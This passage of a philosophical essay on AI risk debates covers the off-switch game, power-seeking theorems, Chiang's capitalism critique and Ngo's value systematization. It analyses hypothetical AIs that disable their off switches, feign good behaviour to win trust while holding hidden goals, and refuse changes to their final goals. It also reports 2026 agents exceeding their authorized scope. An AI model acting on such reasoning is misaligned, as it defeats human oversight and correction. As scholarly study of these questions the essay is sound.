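The calculation assumes that the robot plans ahead, understands its switch and never gets caught. It can also include Zador's worry about retaliation. If there is a 0.02 chance that people discover the tampering and stop the robot before it delivers, the robot expects 0.98 from disabling the switch. That is less than it expects from leaving the switch alone, so it does not tamper. Zador's objection is therefore sound for robots that people can catch.

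A less obvious assumption is that the robot learns nothing when somebody reaches for the switch. Its objective is fixed, so the human is only an obstacle. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell and three co-authors, drops this assumption and considers a robot that wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 0.1 chance of being worth −2. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it lets the human decide, and she stops the plan only when it is harmful, the expected value is 0.9. The robot therefore leaves its off switch working, because the human knows whether the plan is harmful and the robot doesn't.

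This depends on the human being fairly sensible. If she also stops good plans three times in ten, deferring to her is worth only 0.63, and the robot does better by acting alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows this more generally, in a model where the human first tells the robot something about her preferences. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it may leave the switch working only if it is still uncertain about what she wants. A robot that is sure of her preferences learns nothing from her decision to switch it off, and if she sometimes errs, it has a reason to ignore her.

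### Turner's theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to settle mathematically whether the coffee robot is a special case. They cite both sides of the debate, including LeCun and Zador, Pinker and Mitchell. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and ask what the best policy looks like for most of the rewards it could have.

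"Most" here means most of the ways to assign any given set of rewards to the states. For example, if an agent can end up forever in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, there are 24 ways to assign them rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only six, so an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 999 ways of staying on, it would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000. Likewise, Pac-Man does better to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

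Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can choose between two permanent endings has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. They prove that, under certain symmetries, having more options means having more power for most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. But in one of their examples, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of random goals.

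In the theorems' models, agents with no instincts of any kind avoid shutdown for most of the goals they could have. This answers one argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, where LeCun and Zador reasoned that AI systems have no survival instinct because they didn't evolve. The theorems also don't rely on simple goals like "more paperclips". They cover goals that assign a random number to each of a thousand states, which can't be described more briefly than by listing the numbers. An objection that applies only to single-minded machines therefore doesn't refute these results.

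But the theorems don't show that real AI systems will take over. They cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues say that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would take resources from others. They also concede that designers don't pick objectives at random and usually try to specify good ones, but add that this may be difficult. LeCun and Russell left that question unresolved.

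The philosopher David Thorstad develops this criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He says the risk argument has to show that agents would disempower humanity for the sake of power, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The first of his three objections to Turner's argument is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people, and the theorems are mainly about shutdown.

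His second objection replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either telling an AI about Dreamland would make it safe, or a sensible agent would recognise that being in Dreamland is much the same as being off. In the second case, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. This is a good objection to reading the counts as probabilities, but it is weaker against the coffee robot, whose reason to stay on doesn't depend on counting states.

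Thorstad's third objection is that we can infer little about an agent's likely values from what it would prefer if those values were shuffled. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If robbery, blackmail and murder were all added as options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he is law-abiding by luck. He thinks a superintelligence could learn the same preference even with imperfect training. His objection to the theorems seems right, and it supports LeCun's view that designers' choices matter more than what a random objective would favour. But it doesn't show how reliably training would instil a value strong enough to hold when the agent has the whole world to gain.

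In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney replaces Turner's rewards with any ranking of final outcomes and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim. But often nobody can tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, people could watch weak systems for years and see little of the behaviour Russell worries about.

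### Did the critics invent the fixed objective?

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the machine with one fixed objective as the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner minimizes the cost of a journey, and a reinforcement learning system maximizes a sum of rewards. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. Critics sometimes treat such a machine as a fantasy of people who know little about engineering, but Russell co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, and in the 2019 thread he told Rossi to "check the textbook". He thinks the standard model was a mistake, because it took a sensible definition of intelligence for humans, who have their own objectives, and applied it to machines that are supposed to serve ours.

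So the critics didn't invent the fixed objective, though they may have made it look sillier than it is, since a fixed objective can include safeguards. Russell objects that the machine will treat the objective as final, including any mistakes in it. He proposes instead the uncertain machine of the off-switch game, which learns what people want from what they say and do. One could object that this machine also maximizes a fixed objective, namely the average of the objectives it considers possible. Russell accepts this for cases where the uncertainty can never be resolved. When the machine can still learn more about what people want, he says, maximizing the average is wrong because it leaves out the value of learning more.

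LeCun gave Russell a better reply than the one about stupidity when he said that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". A photo labeller doesn't try to reduce its error rate after training. On this view, the standard model describes how people train AI but is much less informative about the trained system's goals.

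That distinction matters even more for language models. Russell can't assume that a trained system will pursue the objective its trainers used, and LeCun can't assume that a safeguard term in that objective will become a safeguard in the system. The penalty is part of the coffee robot's objective, but in a trained model a penalty only makes some behaviour less likely in the situations where graders apply it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that punishing power-seeking when people observe it could end up rewarding more discreet forms of it. For example, trainers who penalized the robot for breaking the switch could end up teaching it to lock the door instead.

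### Guardrails and gradual trust

LeCun's own design would avoid some of this trouble. In the 2019 thread he said autonomous AI would be much easier to control than people, because engineers could change a machine's objective directly. In a 2022 position paper he sketched a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then picks the actions that minimize a cost function, which is partly hardwired and partly learned. He calls this approach "objective-driven AI", and its safeguards are guardrails that constrain every plan the system makes. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI should have something like maternal instincts. LeCun responded that systems should be able to act only towards objectives people give them, subject to guardrails, and named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important guardrails. A few months later he left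 Meta, Facebook's parent company, to build AI around world models.

If such a system worked as described, its engineers could read and edit its objective, which nobody can do with a language model. It is also closer to Russell's standard model than a language model is, because it searches for whatever action scores best. Empathy is hard to write down, so the system would probably have to learn it, and a search for the best score tends to find the places where a learned score is wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised a related problem in 2019 in reply to LeCun's suggestion that a second AI could set the first one's objectives, much as one neural network judges another's output in some methods of generating images. Bengio said that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up repeating the same output.

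Another defence relies on how companies adopt technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system as literal-minded as the paperclip maximizer would fail long before anyone gave it power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a system more important work only after it has done less important work well, so a machine with no common sense would never be given control of a factory.

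This is probably the best answer to the factory version of the story, and it doesn't require designers to foresee everything. It works less well against a machine that understands what people want and behaves well because they are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for during testing and after release. But the coffee robot could pass its tests without deceiving anyone. With a penalty of 0.02 and coffee worth 1, it leaves its switch alone every time. On a task worth 100, with the same chance of being switched off, it expects 99 if it leaves the switch alone and 99.98 if it disables the switch. Its goals haven't changed, but the expected loss from being switched off now exceeds the penalty. Testers would discover this only if they tried the robot at high stakes or made it believe that the stakes were high.

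In 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their authorized scope. This counts against the idea that only fools would build a system that oversteps its limits, since these companies employ safety researchers and had set limits. The disclosures don't show that the agents had a fixed final goal or wanted power for its own sake, since a system can also overstep its limits because it has learned to finish tasks. People also noticed the disclosed failures while they could still respond, as LeCun expects.

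Near the end of the 2019 thread, LeCun listed what he thought everyone could accept: nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable, and people must change them when bad effects appear. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. Bengio thought a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He worried that although mistakes had stayed small while the agents making them were weak, each mistake would do more damage and leave less time to react as companies and machines became more powerful.

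## Chiang: the single-minded machine is a portrait of capitalism

LeCun trusts engineers and their companies to build in safeguards. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang trusts those companies much less. He thinks technologists who fear a machine with one goal and no restraint are really describing their own businesses. He also argues separately, about AI itself, that a truly intelligent machine would notice what it was doing and question it.

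### Musk's strawberries

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed, starts with Elon Musk's example, from *Vanity Fair*, of an AI given the task of picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually destroys civilization and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says that most people find this absurd, but that many technologists don't because they are used to companies that behave this way. A startup tries to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors until it has a monopoly. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things", and Uber persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

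Chiang argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans. Silicon Valley instead imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism." Chiang considers whether technology companies spread fears of AI to distract people from the companies' own conduct. He rejects this because Mark Zuckerberg would then be giving the loudest warnings, and Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang concludes that the fears are probably genuine but reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

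His other argument is about insight. Psychologists use the word for a person's recognition of their own condition, such as a mental illness. Chiang uses it more broadly, for the ability to see patterns in one's own behaviour, and he thinks it would be the best test of human-level cognition in an AI. The strawberry picker can solve problems that no human could, yet it never considers whether its plan is a good idea, which almost every adult has done at some point. Chiang says corporations lack insight too. The people in charge presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He wants companies to recognise what they are doing and practise capitalism differently, without abandoning it.

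### Why people believe it and whether it is true

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A woman may check the stove every night because her childhood home burned down, and one night the stove may be on. But knowing why she worries can make her worry weaker evidence that the stove is on.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that machines like the strawberry picker are a real danger. Suppose also that Musk had a 90 per cent chance of worrying about them if the danger is real, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. Learning that he worries should then raise the reader's estimate to 25 per cent. If Chiang is right that Musk would have worried either way, the estimate should go back to 10 per cent, but no lower. Chiang's explanation is therefore a good reason not to believe in the danger just because billionaires do. It doesn't affect any of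 the five premises, since none of them depends on what billionaires think.

Chiang's remark about the genie and the mathematician is relevant to them, because he is asking why we should expect one kind of superintelligence rather than another. But the mathematician could be as dangerous as Minsky's machine for settling the Riemann hypothesis, and the genie would be safe only if somebody managed to give it the right goal.

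The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He liked the comparison. Evolution, corporations and future AIs all optimize for something, he said, and a corporation can know what people value without acting on it. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy spending time together offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. Alexander objected to treating the resemblance as evidence against the danger. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that they will never exist.

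Alexander was also wary of diagnosing projection, the habit of attributing one's own faults to other people. He had seen amateur therapists tell a patient who thought her husband hated their children that she must unconsciously hate them herself. The therapists were then shocked to learn that he was abusing the children. To show that anyone can find such resemblances, Alexander joked that Einstein, a superstar whose field soaked up the universities' money, naturally imagined stars that suck in everything around them. He added that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. This correction is fair, but Yudkowsky first mentioned paperclips on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, whose outlook may have been similar to Silicon Valley's.

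Alexander is right about the logic but not entirely fair to Chiang. Several of his own readers pointed out that the essay is mainly about capitalism and uses Musk's fears to introduce it. Saying that companies are dangerous in the way Musk thinks AI is dangerous doesn't imply that AI is safe. But Chiang did say that the doomsayers' sincerity "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", so Alexander didn't invent the position he attacked. His worse mistake was to overlook the argument about insight. When a commenter complained that he hadn't answered Chiang's case about AI itself, he replied that he would if Chiang ever made one. He had already quoted part of the argument about insight in his post and treated it as more amateur psychology.

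### Companies as slow AIs

Another science-fiction writer, Charles Stross (2017), made the same comparison between corporations and AIs that December. He told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) connected Stross's view to Chiang's in its report of the talk, and agreed with both.

Stross's version is more useful to defenders of the risk argument. A company may make electric cars or beer or sell life insurance, but if it earns no money, it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. Companies with very different purposes therefore all pursue revenue, and some lobby or bribe governments to keep it coming. Stross correctly calls this instrumental convergence, but he also calls revenue the companies' "paperclip-maximizer goal", which is not quite right, because these companies need money only as a means. He also notes that real companies,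 unlike the maximizer, have "multiple agendas": their official business, profit, expansion, and whatever the person currently in charge wants.

Stross describes companies as having several goals, which is more accurate than Chiang's claim that they are monomaniacal. It also makes them a better example of the danger, because even with several goals they pursue much the same means and do harm that nobody in them wants. No carmaker, oil company or road builder wants anyone to die in a crash, yet car accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, according to Stross.

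The parallel has limits. Companies pursue revenue partly because those that don't will disappear, whereas the argument about AI relies on an agent that plans ahead. Companies also depend on people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a regulator, and they are slow enough for governments to address some of the harm they cause. In the 1930s, for example, brakes on all four wheels were still an optional extra, and regulation has since made cars much safer. Humans have long lived with large companies without losing everything to them, which is some evidence against the premise that a capable enough system would succeed, but companies can't do without human staff. Stross saw little sign that self-directed AI was coming, but he thought the law would cope even worse with AIs that change faster than it can.

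If Chiang is right about companies, LeCun's confidence in safeguards seems less justified. One of Alexander's commenters made this connection, saying that the most likely builders of a runaway AI are corporations that put money first. Anyone who accepts Chiang's description of Silicon Valley should probably think an advanced AI's goal is more likely to leave out things people value.

### Gandhi and the pill

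Chiang uses "insight" for two different abilities, noticing what you are doing and judging that you shouldn't do it. A superintelligent strawberry picker would certainly notice that it had extended a small job to the whole planet and was ignoring everyone's objections. But it could know this without caring, like Bensinger's genie. Chiang says it ought to realize that the fields aren't in "its or anyone else's best interests". They plainly aren't in anyone else's, but they would be against the machine's own interests only if it had some apart from its goal, such as a need for company. Musk's example doesn't give it any.

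Yudkowsky and other defenders often illustrate the point by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him willing to kill people. Gandhi understands that if he takes it, he will probably kill and won't mind doing so. He refuses because he judges the pill by his current values, and by those values the killings would be terrible. Nobody would say he refuses for lack of insight, since he

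refuses more firmly the better he understands the pill.

The strawberry picker would likewise refuse a software update that made it care about people, as Bostrom's 2003 argument about rewriting a top goal implies. Gandhi's case shows that an agent can refuse such a change because it sees clearly, and that we admire the refusal when we share the agent's aim. Even an agent with perfect insight, then, need not change its mind. Some might, but Chiang's argument works only if insight reliably changes the machine's mind.

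Chiang's own example of corporations also counts against him. If their executives are capable of insight and the companies do harm anyway, then insight isn't enough to change what a powerful system does. Even if a company as a whole lacks human-level cognition, as Chiang could reply, companies have become very powerful without it, and the risk argument depends on a machine being powerful, whether or not it passes his test. Mitchell's view that judgment comes with intelligence has the same problem.

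### When reflection does change an aim

People sometimes wake up as Chiang describes. A founder may spend ten years chasing market share and then decide that it wasn't worth it. Often he wanted market share as a means to something else, such as security or his father's respect, and found that market share didn't bring it. A machine could also discover that a means doesn't bring what it wanted, but it couldn't discover this about strawberries if it wanted them for their own sake.

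In other cases a person has several final aims and has been balancing them badly. For example, an executive might care equally about her career and her family but work compulsively, so that she gets 100 units of career success and only 30 of family life. A pill that reduced her ambition would change these to 60 and 90. By her current values, her total would rise from 130 to 150, so she takes the pill, even though she will care less about her career afterwards. A colleague who cared only about his career would foresee the same effects and refuse. Both have full insight, but they choose differently because she already cares about family life, which the pill would improve.

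Chiang's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI with mixed aims than for the strawberry picker. If an AI already cared about people but was harming them through habit or carelessness, it might stop as soon as somebody pointed this out, much as people listen to a friend or a therapist. But reflection can settle a conflict either way. The executive might have decided instead that she had never much liked family life. An AI that had learned both to finish its tasks and to respect people's wishes might conclude that the wishes were getting in the way of the tasks, and some writers expect reflection to turn a mixture of goals into something simpler. Insight makes the premise about human values less likely only if the AI starts with enough concern for people that this concern prevails when it reflects.

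### An obedient AI for ExxonMobil

In *Interview: Ted Chiang*, a March 2021 podcast, Ezra Klein asked about the fear that a superintelligent AI would kill us all. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would worry much less about any new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and a strong safety net. This is a good answer to someone who is afraid of losing their job, but it does little to answer Klein's question, because a safety net would not protect people from a strawberry picker that wanted the whole planet. A less competitive economy might still help by giving companies less reason to rush to build such a machine.

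Chiang also told Klein that nothing in physics prevents a machine from being a moral agent, but that building one might cost as much as the Apollo programme. He didn't think any of the big AI research programmes were trying to build one. This is hard to reconcile with his 2017 claim that a superintelligent AI ought to realize its plan was bad. If moral agency takes a deliberate and expensive effort, a machine could become very capable without it. He was less worried by this because he expected software to improve gradually, from the level of an ant to that of a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee. Gradual improvement would give people time to respond, which weakens the premise that a capable enough system would succeed.

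By 2025 he was objecting to the phrase "the alignment problem". In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview with Crockett (2025), he asked whether we would want ExxonMobil to have an AI that was better than humans at its tasks and did exactly what it was told. He also imagined an AI that did what was best for the world whatever its owner said, and asked which corporation would buy it. He is right that an obedient AI could do a great deal of damage, and that a technical method for giving machines goals wouldn't make companies choose good ones. But both of these machines have the goals somebody meant them to have, so neither question is about a machine like the strawberry picker, which doesn't.

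In the same interview, Chiang said that AI systems "lack preferences" and would continue to for the foreseeable future. A chisel likewise has no preference for being sharp, and a woodworker sharpens it for her own purposes. Chiang later made the point more politically in Gamereactor's *Science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has already dismissed the romanticised idea of AI*, calling generative AI "a tool of corporate power" and not a thinking machine. If advanced AI remains a tool in this sense, the premise that it will act as a goal-directed agent is false, and the danger comes from its owners. This objection is more fundamental than any in the 2017 essay. But the premise doesn't require a machine to feel desire, since a chess program has no feelings and still defends its king against every attack its search finds.

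## Whether reflection would make an AI's goals simple

Most defenders of the case for AI risk treat the paperclip maximizer's single goal as a simplification that makes the story easier to tell. A few treat it as close to a forecast. They think an AI could start out with many aims, reflect on them, and end up with a goal about as simple as making paperclips. Critics who say no real mind would be so single-minded are disputing something these few defenders actually claim.

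### Old values as special cases

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, describes in detail how this might happen. He uses the term for a process in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler values that apply more widely. Beliefs often change in this way. Physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists explain much of animal behavior by its effect on reproduction.

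His clearest example for values is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. Someone might start out believing that she should tell the truth, keep her promises and help people in trouble. She notices that all three tend to make people better off, and decides that they mattered because of their effect on welfare. She still behaves the same way on most days, but honesty is now only a means to welfare, and she will lie when she is sure that a lie would do more good.

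Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, keeping the values one already has. Suppose an agent approves of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 among the first ten numbers and disapproves of the rest. It could remember all five numbers, use the three-part rule "even numbers, but not 10, and also 9", or use the one-part rule "even numbers", which overturns its old verdicts on 9 and 10. Let each remembered number or part of a rule add 1 to an option's penalty, and let each overturned verdict add c. The penalties are then 5, 3 and 1 + 2c, so the agent adopts the one-part rule only if c is less than 1, meaning that it minds changing a verdict less than remembering an exception. Utilitarians care a great deal about simplicity, but most people are more conservative, and hardly anyone feels a need to unify their tastes in food.

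Ngo expects the first AIs with broadly human abilities to have a mixture of values that earned reward in training. People would approve of some of these, such as honesty and obedience, and would have rewarded others by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy. He thinks such an AI would mostly behave acceptably at first, since seizing power would conflict with many of its values. The danger comes when it looks for what its values have in common. It might merge curiosity and a liking for new tools into "gaining power over the world", or it might merge human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards everyone. Ngo acknowledges that all this is very speculative. The change worries him partly because it would be hard to predict or detect.

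### From compression to squiggles

In 2024 Ngo turned part of this into an argument for squiggle maximizers, the AIs that fill the universe with some small, worthless pattern. He was trying to put Yudkowsky's thinking into terms that made sense to him, and he claimed neither that he endorsed the result nor that Yudkowsky would. The argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns, and patterns let an agent describe the world more briefly. More intelligent agents will therefore have more compressed representations.
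2. The simplest goals to represent are sums of many small parts, and they have a wide scope.
3. If an AI's goals come under the same pressure as its beliefs, they will drift towards these simplest goals, which look like squiggles.

The second step needs the most explaining. A goal is "linearly decomposable", in Ngo's terms, if one can score small parts separately and add up the scores. The parts can be regions of space, periods of time, possible worlds or features of the world. The goal of the agent that valued music, forests and proofs, with utility log a + log b + log c, is only partly decomposable. The agent adds up its scores for the three goods, but the value it places on one more forest depends on how many there already are. For a squiggle maximizer, each squiggle is worth one point wherever it is and however many others exist, so the rule for scoring the universe is hardly longer than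 the description of a squiggle.

By wide scope Ngo means that the goal has no tight limits on where it applies. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" sounds more modest than the same goal for the whole reachable universe, but it takes longer to state precisely, because somebody has to decide whether the doorway counts and what happens if a wall comes down. Physics offers a neater boundary, the region that a signal from here could ever reach. Ngo first used goals with no limit at all, but changed this when the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions conflict with the requirements of rational choice. (A gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 points, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on would have infinite expected utility.)

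Ngo argues that training might not prevent the drift. An AI that made squiggles when its trainers wanted help would lose reward, but one that understood its situation might behave well anyway, because earning people's trust would serve almost any long-term goal. Its behaviour would then depend very little on which goal it had. Training usually includes some pressure towards simple solutions, and this pressure could simplify the hidden goal without changing anything the trainers see.

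Ngo finds a human parallel among utilitarians, who disagree about what welfare is. Some give a list of good things, such as knowledge and friendship. Others say welfare is getting what one prefers, which is a shorter theory but gives weight even to a preference for counting blades of grass. Hedonic utilitarians say welfare is only pleasure, and the most extreme want to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If scientists knew which small brain circuit produced pleasure best, making hedonium would be a kind of squiggle maximizing.

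Ngo finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates with intelligence. A commenter on *Value systematization* suggested that people learned to systematize from scientific thinking and then applied the habit to their values. If so, the correlation may reflect education as much as intelligence.

### Does a shorter description change the goal?

Readers of the 2024 essay objected most to the third step, since compressing a description normally doesn't change what it describes. One reader imagined a dim AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. It becomes smarter, learns what even numbers are, and comes to represent its goal as picking an even number. The description is shorter, but the AI still picks from the same five numbers.

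Ngo replied that old goals can't always be translated into new concepts. Somebody who believed that the earth was flat might have wanted to reach its edge. To keep exactly that goal after learning that the earth is round, he would have to keep an imaginary physics in mind just to define it. He is more likely to adopt a goal that fits his new picture of the world, such as reaching the poles or going into space. Similarly, a goal about "air" becomes untidy once an agent knows that air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and 21 per cent oxygen, because the agent has to decide whether slightly different mixtures count.

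This is a good reason to expect a more intelligent AI to revise some of its goals. The number picker would face the same issue if somebody offered it a 12, which its new rule allows but its old list doesn't mention. But it isn't a reason to expect the revised goals to be squiggles. The man who wanted to reach the edge of the earth, for example, ends up at the South Pole, which he would probably recognise as close to what he wanted.

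Another reader pointed out that smarter creatures also develop new goals. A dog's goals seem more complicated than a paramecium's, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. A smarter mind may represent each goal more compactly, but it has more of them.

Ngo later weakened the first step, because compressed knowledge is often slow to use. In principle chemistry follows from the basic laws of physics, but nobody works out how to bake bread that way. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory keeps what she knew about the park's animals and organizes it better. Ngo therefore expects intelligent minds to become more systematic, with general principles at the top and details underneath, even if they store more in total. He thinks this also applies to goals, since an agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts would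 struggle to act. That leaves some pressure towards simpler final goals, but he admits he can't justify it rigorously.

Even a strong preference for simple goals might not lead to squiggles. How simple a goal is depends on the concepts an agent already has, and Ngo argues that a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, as people do. "Maximize power" might then be a fairly simple goal, and "maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complicated. An AI trained on much of what people have written would presumably have a compact concept of human flourishing.

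### Why an AI might keep its values

A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why an agent would want to simplify its values. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, the commenter argued, discovering that a simpler W underlies them gives it no reason to switch to W. It could use W as a rough guide when short of time and check its plans against X, Y and Z later. Ngo answered that values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone committed to both honesty and kindness may have no settled way to choose when the two conflict, and working one out can change what both commitments mean.

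The commenter's question is awkward for many defenders of the risk argument, because they also agree with Bostrom that an AI would refuse to change its final goal. An AI that valued honesty and foresaw itself turning into a squiggle maximizer should refuse to change as firmly as Gandhi refuses the pill. Defenders can hold both views if the change happens before the AI can foresee or control it, or so gradually that no single step looks bad.

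Ngo considers the AI's resistance a serious reason to doubt his argument, and thinks it would apply no matter how intelligent AIs became. He also expects early AIs to be more conservative than people. A neural network can be far larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, and can learn from far more data than one lifetime's experience provides, so it has less need to economize.

People would also try to stop the drift, for instance by studying a model's internal workings or training it on situations designed to make it misbehave. Ngo admits that relying on this more or less assumes alignment will succeed. But the pressure towards simplicity might help these efforts. An AI that only pretends to be helpful needs both a hidden goal and the reasoning that connects it to helpful behaviour. If the hidden goal hardly ever affects what the AI does, training may simplify the AI by discarding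 that goal, leaving an AI whose only aim is to help. Ngo calls this kind of change, in which values become narrower and more specific, value concretization. The same pressure could therefore simplify a hidden goal or remove it, and the argument from compression doesn't establish which is more likely.

Ngo has since developed a different picture, coalitional agency, in which an intelligent agent is made up of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. He uses two cake lovers, Alice and Bob, to explain what can go wrong when such agents merge their goals into one utility function. In a simple case, there are ten cakes, each person values every cake equally, and the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of what they get. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, the agent gives Alice all ten cakes, because that scores 5.1, while an even split scores 5 and giving Bob all ten scores 4.9. With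 equal weights, every division scores 5, so the slightest bribe could determine who gets the cakes. Bob would do better to insist on a fair procedure, such as letting one of them cut and the other choose.

The example depends on each cake being worth as much as the last. If Alice and Bob had utilities log a and log b, the merged agent with the same unequal weights would give Alice 5.1 cakes and Bob 4.9 and still be an ordinary utility maximizer. So an AI can keep several values without being a coalition. A coalition might protect its members better in situations none of them had foreseen, because each would keep some control over decisions.

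One commenter thought coalitions would be unstable because the members might choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that countries do sometimes become dictatorships, but they tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. If minds work the same way, capable AIs may well keep several different values. That would help humans only if at least one member of the coalition cared about them and had enough influence to protect them.

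### Yudkowsky's one in four

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the 2024 essay that nothing important in his argument depends on the squiggles being small or simple, though he thinks small ones are an obvious guess. If each thing scores one point, an AI gets the most points from a given amount of matter by making the smallest things that count. A kilogram of steel makes a thousand one-gram paperclips, but it would make a billion if something weighing a millionth of a gram also counted as a paperclip.

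When a commenter asked for a number, Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would use most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He had never considered the question before that day, and thought the guess could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. He first gave it as odds of one to three, and moving those odds by two orders of magnitude changes the probability to about 0.3 per cent or about 97 per cent. The guess is too uncertain to be much of a forecast, but if it is roughly right, most uncontrolled superintelligences would want something else. Someone who completely refuted the squiggle scenario would still have to address the other three-quarters of cases.

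He also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, might produce preferences much faster than evolution and experience produced ours. Some of those preferences might survive reflection, though he thought this was much less likely. Or random details of how the AI first reflected on itself might become permanent.

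Yudkowsky does rely on the claim that the products would be worthless. He wrote that nickel squiggles as big as a solar system would be worth no more than tiny ones, even to someone with a very generous view of what has value. But being worthless is different from being simple. Hedonium would be simple, yet anyone who thinks pleasure is good must think it has some value. A galaxy of intricate clocks that nobody ever saw would be worthless despite its complexity.

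Human extinction is also different from a worthless future. An AI that wanted a universe full of happy alien creatures might kill us to make room for them. That would be dreadful for us, but the universe it made would still have value. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim, that the future would be worthless, to answer people who would be content for smarter minds to replace us. To argue that humans are in danger, he only needs to show that the AI's goals leave us out and that we are in its way.

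### How much would have to go wrong

His case for the stronger claim dates to 2009, when he argued that human value is fragile as well as complicated. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy most but not care whether they were about anything real, so it would produce the joy of discovery without any discovery. A future could also contain everything we want except anyone conscious to experience it. Most people would say that each of these futures had lost nearly everything of value, even though only one thing was missing.

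The argument depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. If the future's worth were the average of ten ingredients, an AI that got nine right and left out the tenth would achieve 90 per cent of what was possible. The same AI would achieve nothing if the ingredients were multiplied together. Yudkowsky claims only that some ingredients work like this. Consciousness is a convincing example, but a future without music would still be worth having. An AI with slightly wrong values might therefore produce a slightly worse future or a worthless one, depending on which value it lacked.

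His examples are most persuasive for a mind that shapes the whole future alone and maximizes its idea of the good, and less persuasive for an AI that leaves people in charge, because people would get bored and ask for something else. They also don't show that every unintended goal would be worthless. An AI trained on billions of conversations might want something like conversations, and the value of a universe full of them would depend partly on whether anyone in it was conscious.

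### A small target and a good aim

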